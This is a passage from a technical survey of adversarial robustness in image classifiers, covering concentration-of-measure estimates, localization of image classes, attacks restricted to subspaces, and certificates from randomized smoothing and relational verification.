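Whether the error-region theorems apply to a collection of pictures depends on its concentration function. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated this function for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They searched for a set that holds a given share of the pictures, such as 5 per cent, and has as few other pictures as possible nearby. A classifier that made all its errors inside such a set would be about as robust as any classifier with that error rate can be.

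For perturbations measured by the maximum norm, researchers drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10, the best error set they found contained 5.9 per cent of the test images, and 18.1 per cent were either in it or within 8/255 of it. So in principle, a classifier with a 6 per cent error rate could keep its error rate under attack to 18.1 per cent.

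Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead. With the same limit on perturbation size, their best set held 5.2 per cent of the pictures, and only 6.3 per cent were in it or close enough for an attacker to move into it. Both 18.1 and 6.3 per cent are estimates of the lowest possible error rate under attack for a classifier that gets about 5 per cent of unaltered pictures wrong, not measurements of a trained network. The lower estimate is better because, apart from sampling error, each set a search finds shows that the minimum is at least that low.

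Prescott and colleagues also tested the two methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the right answer is known. If a set holds half the data, at least 84.13 per cent of the data must lie in the set or within a maximum-norm distance of 1 from it. Their method found a set for which this share was 84.18 per cent. For every set found using boxes, it was 100 per cent.

An example suggests why half-spaces do so well on pictures. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly the brightest 5 per cent of photographs. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 can raise a photograph's average brightness by at most 8 steps. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so only those just below the cut-off are at risk.

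Trained networks have a much higher error rate under attack than the estimated minimum. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their sets with a network that had undergone adversarial training, or training on perturbed pictures. The network got 12.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 wrong before the attack and 53.0 per cent after it, while a set with a slightly higher initial error rate reached only 29.2 per cent. The network was also far from the limit on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3. Its error rate was 10.7 per cent, and the half-spaces later brought the estimated minimum down to under 2 per cent. Mahloujifar and colleagues' best set had reached 8.3 per cent, which they took as a sign that the network was close to the limit.

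The Euclidean results are similar. On CIFAR-10, the best set grew from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent of the images with a perturbation budget of 0.49. This concentration is far too weak to explain the attacks on trained networks.

A good objection to these estimates, however, is that no one would expect a real classifier to put its errors where the search puts them. Zhang and Evans (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The set with the fewest neighbours lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the boundary between the classes. Inputs there are the easiest to classify. A trained classifier makes its mistakes near the boundary, where many more inputs are close by.

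To correct for this, Zhang and Evans used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people had labelled each picture. They define a picture's label uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the share of people who chose its official label and the largest share who chose any other label. If 70 per cent say "cat", the official label, and 25 per cent say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.55. More than 80 per cent of the pictures score below 0.1. The pictures that leading robust networks got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required their error sets to average at least 0.17.

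For classifiers with an 8 per cent error rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, accounting for ambiguous pictures lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90 to about 82 per cent. Ambiguous pictures therefore seem to matter more than concentration alone, which lowers the limit by only about 2 points beyond the 8 per cent of ordinary errors. The best trained network at the time reached 66 per cent, which leaves 16 points unexplained. The gap may be larger, because the search that gave 82 per cent may have missed sets that would raise the limit.

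### When a robust classifier can exist

These measurements leave open which distributions allow a robust classifier. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that one condition is necessary for this and a stronger one is sufficient. The necessary condition is that a class puts nearly all its probability into a set of tiny volume. They call this "concentration", but it can help a classifier, unlike concentration of measure, which hurts one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling such a class localized.

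A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The classifier must place nearly all pictures of that class deeper than ε inside the label's region, because an attacker could push out any that were closer to the boundary. But very little of the region's volume is that deep. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the part deeper than ε is a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^d of the volume. For d = 150,528 and ε = 0.001, that is about one part in 10⁶⁵. Pal and colleagues use the Brunn–Minkowski theorem to extend this to regions of other shapes.

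A class of images can easily occupy a tiny fraction of the d-dimensional cube, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. If knowing the earlier pixels confined each new value to half its range, the class would fill at most one part in 2^d of the cube.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localized and well separated, meaning that each class has its own tiny set and images of other classes almost never come within 2ε of it. The classifier can then give each set's label to everything within ε of that set. Localization alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set.

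Their example uses a sphere of radius 1. Half the data belongs to a class within 0.1 of a point P, measured along the surface, with all distances up to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut between the two classes separates them perfectly. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can push only the tenth of the first class nearest the cut across it. In high dimensions almost none of the second class is near the cut, so the attacker succeeds on about 5 per cent of the data. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere gives no information here because the density of the first class grows without limit near P.

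The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one. For data near a few low-dimensional subspaces, Pal and colleagues built a classifier with certificates. It expresses an input in terms of training examples and takes a vote among their labels. They tested it on MNIST against randomized smoothing, a standard defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Their classifier still recognised digits after perturbations that lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy to chance. The test favoured their method because they allowed only perturbations that they had already proved would not change its answer.

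### The same pictures at four resolutions

The 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tests whether classes are localized and whether higher dimension makes attacks easier. Earlier comparisons often used different pictures at each size. Shafahi and colleagues instead enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels. This is a weak test of whether dimension matters, because a classifier can average each block to recover the original picture, and an attacker then has to change each value by as much as before.

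Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large pictures and shrank them. They used three collections:

- VegSeed: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30: 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB: 17,411 AI-generated pictures, where the task is to tell which of 10 generators made each one.

The measure of localization was the volume of the smallest box around each class, with its sides aligned to the main directions in which the class varies. If the volume in d dimensions is written as e^(−λd), then e^(−λ) is the typical length of a side, on a scale where colour values range from 0 to 1. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

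Part of this rise may come from the method. A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than d pictures, and VegSeed has only 300 per class, so the researchers added rotated, cropped and filtered copies to reach at least 30,000 per class. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. At 96 × 96 pixels, d is 27,648, so there were barely more pictures than dimensions, which alone makes some sides of the box too short. The problem is much smaller at 32 × 32, where d is 3,072, and λ was already well above zero there for every class.

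Even the lowest values of λ make the cube theorem useless. A class that fits into a volume of e^(−λd) must reach a density of at least e^(λd) somewhere, so U is at least that large. If m is the mean squared change per colour value, then ε² = md, and the bound becomes

1 − exp(d(λ − πm)) / (2π√(md)).

The theorem's lower bound on the attack's success rate is positive only if πm is at least roughly λ. For λ = 0.80, m has to be at least about 0.25, which means that each value typically changes by half its full range. That is enough to turn every picture plain grey. The attacks in the study typically needed an m between 0.000001 and 0.0001. At 32 × 32 pixels and m = 0.0001, the lower bound is a negative number with over a thousand digits.

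Localization doesn't show that the classes are separated. Boxes around whole collections were nearly as small as boxes around single classes. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for all of VegSeed and 2.46 for all of ResynthDB. So most of the localization comes from features that the pictures in a collection share, such as smoothness, and does not distinguish one class from another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider strong localization, which includes separation, generally intractable to check on real images.

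They therefore attacked actual networks of four designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. They trained each design in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoiser. Repeating this for three image collections at four resolutions (64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square) produced 192 networks, each handling only one resolution. The attacker knew the weights and followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed.

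The researchers recorded the mean squared change at which the attack had succeeded on 90 per cent of the pictures that the network originally got right. For the most robust network at each resolution, their figures convert as follows:

| Collection and measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, typical change per value (steps of 255) | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
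| VegSeed, Euclidean length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, typical change per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, Euclidean length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, typical change per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB, Euclidean length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

By the researchers' measure, attacks almost always became easier as resolution increased. Across the 32 combinations of design and training on Food-30 and ResynthDB, 94 of the 96 increases in resolution reduced the change needed per value. Both exceptions were MobileNets on ResynthDB. The change needed rose slightly between 64 and 128 pixels for the one with JPEG compression, and stayed almost the same between 256 and 400 pixels for the one with normal training.

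The Euclidean length needed for an attack grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 from the lowest resolution to the highest, so an attacker with a fixed limit on that length would generally find larger pictures harder to attack. Attacks became easier only relative to the cube's diagonal, which grew by a factor of 6.25.

The length needed would grow by the full factor of 6.25 if a larger picture only repeated the information in the smaller one, as with copied pixels, and would stay the same if the data behaved like the Gaussian example. The results lie in between, with ResynthDB closest to the Gaussian case. This doesn't necessarily mean that its pictures are concentrated, because networks may be telling the generators apart by faint, fine detail, which larger pictures contain more of and which an attacker can overwrite with a small perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that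 weak cues amplify the effect.

The CLIP classifier resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so its encoder always receives the same number of values. The trend appeared with CLIP too, so the size of the network's input can't be the whole cause.

### Choosing the wrong label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extend the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every label covers at least a fraction V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra length of about √(ln(1/V)/π) to reach a chosen label. For V = 1 per cent, this is 1.2, whatever the dimension d. If the budget for an untargeted attack grows in proportion to √d, the extra length becomes negligible by comparison as d increases.

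The theorem again needs classes with a bounded density, which the researchers' own measurements contradict. The assumption about V is also doubtful, because a classifier could be accurate without giving each label a fair share of the cube, contrary to what the researchers argue. Photographs fill almost none of the cube and nearly all the rest looks like noise, so a classifier could recognise every photograph correctly and still give all the noise the same label.

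The mean squared change for a targeted attack was between 2.2 and 3.9 times that for an untargeted one, averaged over targets, and up to 6.5 times for the hardest target. The ratio mostly fell as resolution rose to 256 pixels. Between 256 and 400 pixels it rose in five of the six comparisons, and for ResynthDB it ended slightly higher than at 64 pixels. The researchers attribute the exceptions mainly to numerical noise in ResynthDB, where the perturbations are tiny, but three of the five rises were in the other two collections. They also report that the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank throughout, although it grew slightly at the last step for the hardest ResynthDB target. A shrinking absolute gap is weak evidence because both kinds of attack needed less change per value at higher resolution.

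The study leaves open whether geometry, the structure of real pictures or the design of the networks causes the main trend. Its figures suggest that the network matters a great deal. On Food-30 at 400 × 400 pixels, adversarial training, which changes neither the pictures nor the number of dimensions, raised the change per value needed to fool ResNet-50 almost sixfold. Increasing the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels per side lowered it by a factor of only 2.4 for the adversarially trained version.

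## Why a bound for all directions does not cover a subspace

The impossibility theorems show that most inputs lie close to the other decision region, but this doesn't imply that an attacker who searches only a subspace V can usually find a short way into it. An attacker who can move in all directions can use every perturbation in V and many others. So, as Dohmatob and colleagues note, the inputs that can reach the other region within V are a subset of those that can reach it when all directions are allowed. The theorems set a minimum size only for the larger set, so the smaller one may be empty.

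### A subspace that lacks only one dimension

The earlier classifier for Gaussian data is wrong exactly when the first coordinate is below −2.33. With a budget of 4.65, an attacker can reach an error from 99 per cent of inputs. If the attacker can change every coordinate except the first, the subspace has 150,527 of the 150,528 dimensions, but no budget is large enough to turn a correct answer into an error.

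Any fixed subspace V smaller than the full space has some direction perpendicular to it. A classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to that direction gives the same output after any perturbation within V. So a theorem that covers all classifiers with a given error rate can't guarantee a fooling rate above zero for a fixed V. A useful theorem has to assume something about how V relates to the classifier, or let the attacker draw V at random.

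Moving within V never changes the part of the input perpendicular to V, so the space divides into parallel slices, and the attacker stays in the slice where the input started. For Gaussian data, the distribution within each slice is a k-dimensional Gaussian, so the isoperimetric inequality holds there. If errors fill 1 per cent of every slice, a budget of 3.33 is enough to reach an error from at least 84 per cent of inputs, as in the full space, even when k = 1.

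In the example, if V is the first coordinate alone, every slice is a line on which errors have 1 per cent of the probability. If V is all the other coordinates, 1 per cent of the slices consist entirely of errors and the rest contain none. Because the errors are spread over the slices so differently, an attacker does as well in the one-dimensional subspace as in the full space but gains nothing from the 150,527-dimensional one.

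### Getting into a ball

The bound for all directions also fails to cover a small subspace when the set is a ball, which has no special directions. The failure therefore doesn't depend on V being exactly perpendicular to the gradient, as it is in the half-space example.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with d = 10,000, and the negative region is a ball around the origin that contains half of the inputs, which gives it a radius of almost exactly 100. The lengths of the inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.71, so the inputs outside the ball are mostly just outside it. An attacker who can move an input in any direction moves it straight towards the origin, and a budget of 0.7 is enough to bring about 68 per cent of the outside inputs into the ball.

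Now let V be any fixed 10-dimensional subspace, and suppose the attacker can move inputs only along directions in V. The attacker's best move is to set the input's component in V to zero. That component has a typical length of √10, or about 3.2. For an input of length 100.5, removing the component leaves a length of √(100.5² − 10), or about 100.45, which is still outside the ball. The attacker can move only inputs within about 0.05 of the ball into it, and these make up about 6 per cent of the inputs outside. A larger budget doesn't help, because moving further within V makes the input longer again.

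The gradient points straight out from the centre, so V has an alignment of about 0.03 with it. Because the boundary curves away from the attacker, no budget is enough for an attack within V. If the boundary were flat, the required budget would only rise from 0.7 to about 22. Dohmatob and colleagues use a ball to show that one of their own guarantees for subspaces needs an upper limit on the budget.

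### Getting out of it

For inputs inside the ball, the curvature helps the attacker. If an input of length 99.5 moves 12 units perpendicular to its own direction, its length becomes √(99.5² + 12²), or about 100.2, which puts it outside the ball. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every input. So an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can add the same vector of length 12 to every input inside the ball and move about 68 per cent of them out. A vector of length 20 moves about 99 per cent out.

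| What the attacker may do | Outside inputs moved in | Inside inputs moved out |
|---|---|---|
| Any perturbation up to length 0.7 | 68% | 68% |
| A fixed 10-dimensional subspace, no limit on length | 6% | 100% |
| A fixed line, no limit on length | 0.6% | 100% |
| The same vector of length 12 for every input | 0% | 68% |

A theorem about all directions describes the first row, which is the same in both columns. The other rows differ completely, so no formula that uses only the full-space fooling rate and the dimension k could predict them.

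The right-hand column also shows that a subspace perpendicular to the gradient is sometimes useful to an attacker. The July 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues stated that moving within such a subspace could never bring an input closer to the boundary. The published version adds the condition that f is convex, which holds for an attacker trying to enter the ball but not for one trying to leave.

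### The theorem on compact regions

The same preprint turns the easy direction into a general theorem. If the positive region is compact (closed and bounded) and the inputs in it are spread uniformly, a single vector can move nearly all of them out.

The proof starts with a ball of radius 1. Adding a vector of length ε to every input shifts the whole ball by ε, and the inputs that fail to leave are those in the overlap between the shifted ball and the original. The overlap is shaped like a lens and fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4). The share of inputs that leave is therefore at least

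1 − (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≥ 1 − exp(−dε²/8).

For other shapes, the preprint uses the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality, which implies that among all regions of a given volume, a ball overlaps most with shifted copies of itself, on average over random shifts. A random shift is therefore at least as likely to move a random point out of any other region as out of a ball of the same volume. If R is the radius of that ball, then by the theorem some direction has a fooling rate of at least 1 − exp(−dε²/(32R²)).

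Uniformity is a much stronger assumption than it may appear. In a ball of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions, uniformly spread inputs are typically about 0.01 from the surface, while Gaussian inputs inside the ball are typically about 0.5 from it. Adding one fixed vector of length 4 moves about 95 per cent of the uniform inputs out of the ball, but only about 9 per cent of the Gaussian inputs that were inside. Photographs are even further from uniform, since each class fills a tiny part of the cube of possible pictures.

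Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the assumption of uniformly distributed data could be replaced by a weaker one, that the density stays above some positive minimum. The weaker assumption doesn't guarantee a fooling rate near 100 per cent. If 99 per cent of the data lies close to the centre of the ball and the other 1 per cent is spread evenly through it, the density is everywhere at least a hundredth of the uniform density, but a short vector moves at most 1 per cent of the inputs out of the ball.

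Another difficulty with pictures is that any exit from the region counts as a success in the theorem, even if the result is not a valid picture. Suppose a classifier labels every picture in the cube positive and everything outside the cube negative. No valid picture fools this classifier. But with d = 150,528, the theorem guarantees that some vector of length 3 moves more than 99 per cent of uniformly random pictures out of the positive region. The vector does this by making some pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

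The version published in 2023 omits this theorem, although its concluding remarks still mention the result. The theorem is a correct statement about geometry, but it explains little about attacks on photographs.

### One perturbation per input, or one for all

Much of the confusion comes from the order in which the attacker makes choices. Three claims sound alike:

- For most inputs, there is a small perturbation that changes the label.
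- There is one small subspace that contains such a perturbation for most inputs.
- There is one small vector that changes the label of most inputs.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and the impossibility theorems prove only the first. The difference between the claims can be large. In the ball example, 68 per cent of the outside inputs can be moved into the ball by a perturbation of 0.7, but each has to move towards the centre from a different side. No single vector, of any length, moves more than about 0.2 per cent of them into the ball.

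Even on a line, one of the bottom two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose the negative region runs from −1 to 1, and the inputs are −1.4 and 1.4. With a budget of 0.5, both inputs can reach the region, so the line has a fooling rate of 100 per cent. But one input has to move right and the other left, so any single vector works for at most one of them. The fooling rate of a one-dimensional subspace can therefore overstate that of a universal perturbation.

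*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) compares the two kinds of attacker by the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker who must use the same vector on every picture can only maximize the average loss. One who can choose a new vector for each picture can maximize the loss on each separately, which makes the average at least as high and often much higher.

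All three claims are about whether a perturbation exists, not how hard it is to find. In the ball example, an outside input at length 100.5 has a perturbation of length 0.5 that works, but an attacker who doesn't know where the centre is and picks a line at random will miss the ball more than 99 per cent of the time. For inputs inside, the shortest way out is just as short and just as hard to guess, but a much longer random vector nearly always works. So proving that the boundary is close doesn't establish how hard the search is, and an attacker can search easily without finding the nearest point of the boundary.

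### Bounds that do carry over

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given length changes a classifier's answer at some input. A certificate for the full space also holds for any subspace, because every perturbation in the subspace is also in the full space.

The majority vote over noisy copies in randomized smoothing comes with a certificate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each coordinate, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. With two labels, the vote cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

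σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With more labels, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019.

Moving the input by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. In the worst case, the winning label's region is again a half-space and the cloud moves directly towards its boundary, so p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ). This is still above one half as long as t is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. The defender estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

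For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the margin. At the input (3, 1) in the two-dimensional example, with σ = 1, the noisy copies get the positive label with probability Φ(1.6), or 94.5 per cent, and the formula gives the margin of 1.6. An attacker confined to a subspace needs a perturbation of this radius divided by the alignment. Along the line in direction (4, −3), the alignment is zero and the attacker never succeeds, so the certificate greatly understates the classifier's robustness to that attack.

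A small certificate is therefore weak evidence that a restricted attack will work. Small certificates are also hard to avoid when d is large. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) cites a proof that, for a fixed amount of noise, the certified radius has an upper limit that does not grow with d, while the typical length of a picture grows with √d.

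### Certificates with a shape

Defenders can also build a certificate that treats some directions differently from others. One way is to add noise only in some directions, which *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) suggests for inputs that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. On its own, the smoothing argument then covers only perturbations within that subspace.

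Pfrommer and colleagues first discard most directions. They find the principal components of the training pictures, the directions in which the pictures vary most, and keep the leading ones. Their classifier projects each input onto these, adds the noise there, and votes as usual. If the certified radius in the reduced space is R, the answer stays the same for every perturbation whose projection onto the kept directions has length at most R. The certified region is therefore a cylinder with radius R in the kept directions and no limit in the others.

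They had a good reason to discard the other directions. On CIFAR-10, 620 of the 3,072 components account for 99 per cent of the variance, and the remaining 2,452 contribute almost nothing to what a picture looks like. When Pfrommer and colleagues confined a white-box attack to those 2,452 components, it still fooled an ordinary network, although it needed about four times the maximum norm to match the success rate of an unrestricted attack. This is direct evidence that a subspace with almost no useful content can contain many adversarial perturbations.

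For the defence itself, they kept 450 components on CIFAR-10 and 150 on SVHN, a set of house number photographs. They measured the certified region by its volume inside the cube of valid pictures, which has volume 1.

| | Accuracy on original pictures | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
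| SVHN, projected smoothing | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

The improvement of 1,202 orders of magnitude is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so making the radius of an ordinary ball about 2.5 times as long would have the same effect on its volume. For SVHN, the factor is about 7.6.

More importantly, the whole gain is in the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radius in the kept directions is about the same as with ordinary smoothing. An attacker who knows about the defence will use the kept directions, where the cylinder is little better than a ball. Many existing attacks already come close to doing so, because the leading principal components of photographs are mostly broad, smooth patterns, much like the low frequencies that those attacks search.

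### Certificates against universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a weaker threat than a separate perturbation for each picture, so a defender should be able to prove more about it. But the proof has to consider several pictures at once. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, describe the basic case, in which two pictures each have an adversarial perturbation but don't share one. A method that checks the pictures one at a time finds both vulnerable and can't rule out a shared perturbation.

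The verifier RACoon bounds the network's output on several pictures by linear functions of the perturbation. It then searches for a weighted average of these bounds that is positive for every allowed perturbation. If it finds one, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on all of the pictures at once, because at least one bound must be positive wherever the average is. RACoon adjusts the bounds for the different pictures together to make such an average easier to find.

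RACoon was tested on groups of ten CIFAR-10 pictures. For a network trained to be easy to verify, checking each picture separately proved an accuracy of at least 46 per cent against a shared vector with a maximum norm of 3/255. RACoon raised this to 71 per cent. For a smaller network at 6/255, it raised the figure from 17 to 39 per cent. Some of the gain probably comes from RACoon's tighter bounds on single pictures. An earlier method that used the shared vector only at the network's input reached 50 and 17 per cent on the same two networks.

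Xu and Singh train networks to resist universal perturbations. Their method, CITRUS, computes an adversarial perturbation for each picture in a small batch, then trains the network to withstand, on each picture, small boxes of perturbations around those computed for the other pictures. It leaves out the picture's own perturbation because one that fools only a single picture is useless as a universal attack.

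At a maximum norm of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network trained with CITRUS classified 63.1 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, about 10 points more than the best earlier method of certified training. Its certified accuracy against shared vectors was 39.9 per cent, slightly lower than the 41.6 per cent achieved by one of the earlier methods. At 2/255, CITRUS did better than the earlier methods on both measures, with 83.5 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 67.0 per cent certified accuracy. The certificates cover an attacker who can choose a new vector for every five pictures, so they may understate the network's accuracy against an attacker who must use one vector for the whole collection.

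A low certified accuracy does not mean that attacks succeed. A network adversarially trained against universal perturbations got 94.9 per cent of unaltered pictures right, but the verifier could certify only 1.5 per cent. The other pictures may be vulnerable, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose for that network.

*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether selected units in the network are on or off. Such methods are still at an early stage. Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, where most of the low-dimensional attacks were tested. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) still described proofs that relate several inputs as "much underexplored" compared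 with proofs about one input at a time.

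## Random subspaces and the square-root rule

An attacker who fixes a subspace in advance may pick one that runs parallel to the decision boundary. Drawing the subspace at random makes this very unlikely and makes the attacker's chances easy to calculate. A random subspace of dimension k usually has an alignment close to √(k/d) with the gradient, so an attack on a linear classifier needs a perturbation of about √(d/k) times the margin.

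### Why the alignment is close to √(k/d)

Let u be the gradient rescaled to length 1. The alignment is the length of u's projection onto V, which depends only on the position of u relative to V. So instead of fixing u and drawing V at random, we can let V be the span of the first k coordinate axes and draw u uniformly at random from all vectors of length 1. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The squared alignment is the sum of the first k squares, so it averages k/d.

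The alignment also varies little from draw to draw. Its standard deviation is about 1/√(2d) unless k is very small or close to d. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the alignment averages about 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.007.

For a standard ImageNet picture, with d = 150,528, the rule gives:

| Dimension k | Typical alignment | Budget, as a multiple of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 388 |
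| 10 | 0.008 | 123 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 12 |
| 15,053 (a tenth of d) | 0.32 | 3.2 |

The first row is only a rough guide because the required perturbation varies a lot from one random line to another. It is more than 575 times the margin for half of all random lines, and more than 3,000 times for one in ten.

This partly explains the original puzzle of why one random direction is nearly useless but a thousand are enough. Suppose a picture lies 0.5 from a flat boundary. Along one random line, the boundary is typically hundreds of units away. For comparison, an all-black picture and an all-white one are 388 apart. By combining 1,000 random directions, an attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length 6.1, the same length as changing every colour value by four steps out of 255. Halving that length requires four times as many directions.

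### Semi-random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved the rule in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They called the setting semi-random noise because the subspace is random but the attacker picks the shortest perturbation in it that changes the label. With k = 1 this is ordinary random noise, which two of them had already analysed for linear classifiers, and with k = d it is an unrestricted attack.

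Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation in the full space, and r_V the length of the shortest one in V. For a linear classifier with L labels, the theorem states that

√ζ₁ · √(d/k) · r ≤ r_V ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/k) · r

with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on k and δ but not on d. For δ = 0.05 and k = 250, the budget is between 0.90 and 1.13 times what the rule predicts. For k = 1, the range runs from 0.31 to 33 times.

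With 1,000 labels, δ has to be about 0.00005 for the theorem to hold with 90 per cent probability. Such a small δ widens the range only slightly when k is large. In a subspace with 1 per cent of an ImageNet picture's dimensions, the range is 0.92 to 1.09.

The theorem extends to curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. If R is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the most sharply bent point, they require

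R ≥ 5 · ζ₂ · (d/k) · r.

The range for r_V then widens, with its lower limit multiplied by a further factor of 0.875 and its upper limit by a further factor of 1.45. For k = d/100, R must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary.

The condition is strict because the attacker travels a long way almost parallel to the boundary. Over a distance of √(d/k) · r, the surface of a ball of radius R curves away by about (d/k) · r²/(2R). With R = 5(d/k) · r, that is a tenth of r, which hardly matters. In the earlier example in 10,000 dimensions, with an input 0.5 outside the ball and a subspace with k = 10, the condition requires a radius of at least 2,500. The ball's radius is only 100, and the rule fails badly.

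Fawzi and colleagues then tested the rule on four trained networks: LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. They used 1,000 pictures for each network and drew a new subspace for every picture. When the subspace had between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimensions, the perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. This ratio varied more from picture to picture when k was small. At a hundredth of the dimensions, its standard deviation was 0.34 on MNIST, where k is about 8, and 0.06 for VGG-F, where k is about 1,500.

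They infer from this close fit that the networks' boundaries are nearly flat. Instead of measuring R, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices through a few pictures. The boundaries looked flat except where the regions of three labels met, and the condition allows sharp corners there. A slice can easily miss a bend in another direction, so the measured lengths are better evidence than the plots.

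In another demonstration, the allowed directions were images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The subspace had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the full image space, and a combination of the words too faint to see still changed the label. The subspace was not uniformly random, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The randomness can also come from the classifier. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that if a linear classifier's weights are random, the noise needed to change its answer is about √d times the distance to the boundary. The Gaussian noise may be correlated between coordinates, as in a smooth pattern.

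### From single inputs to fooling rates

In a 2020 doctoral thesis at Cornell, Chuan Guo, one of SimBA's designers, studied the share of inputs for which a perturbation within a random subspace can fool the classifier. The thesis covers Gaussian data and negative regions that are half-spaces or balls. Dohmatob, Guo and colleagues later removed the Gaussian assumption from the half-space result.

Their version says that for any t between 0 and √(k/d), with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2) over the draw of V, the fooling rate FR(V; ε) is at least the share of positive inputs with a margin of at most

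(√(k/d) − t) · ε.

The quantity t is an allowance for unlucky draws. A larger t makes the result more likely to hold but lowers the guaranteed fooling rate.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with d = 10,000, and the boundary is flat and passes through the origin. The margins of the positive inputs are then distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. With k = 100 and ε = 10, the expected alignment is 0.1, so the attacker can move an input 1 unit toward the boundary, which is enough to cross it for 68 per cent of inputs. An attacker free to move in any direction would get the same result with ε = 1. A typical input has length 100, so the restricted attacker changes it by a tenth of its length.

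Setting t = 0.03 gives a failure term of 2exp(−4.5), or 2.2 per cent, so with about 98 per cent probability the alignment is at least 0.07 and the fooling rate at least 52 per cent. This guarantee is conservative, because the actual chance of an alignment below 0.07 is only a few in a million, and with 98 per cent probability the fooling rate is at least about 61 per cent.

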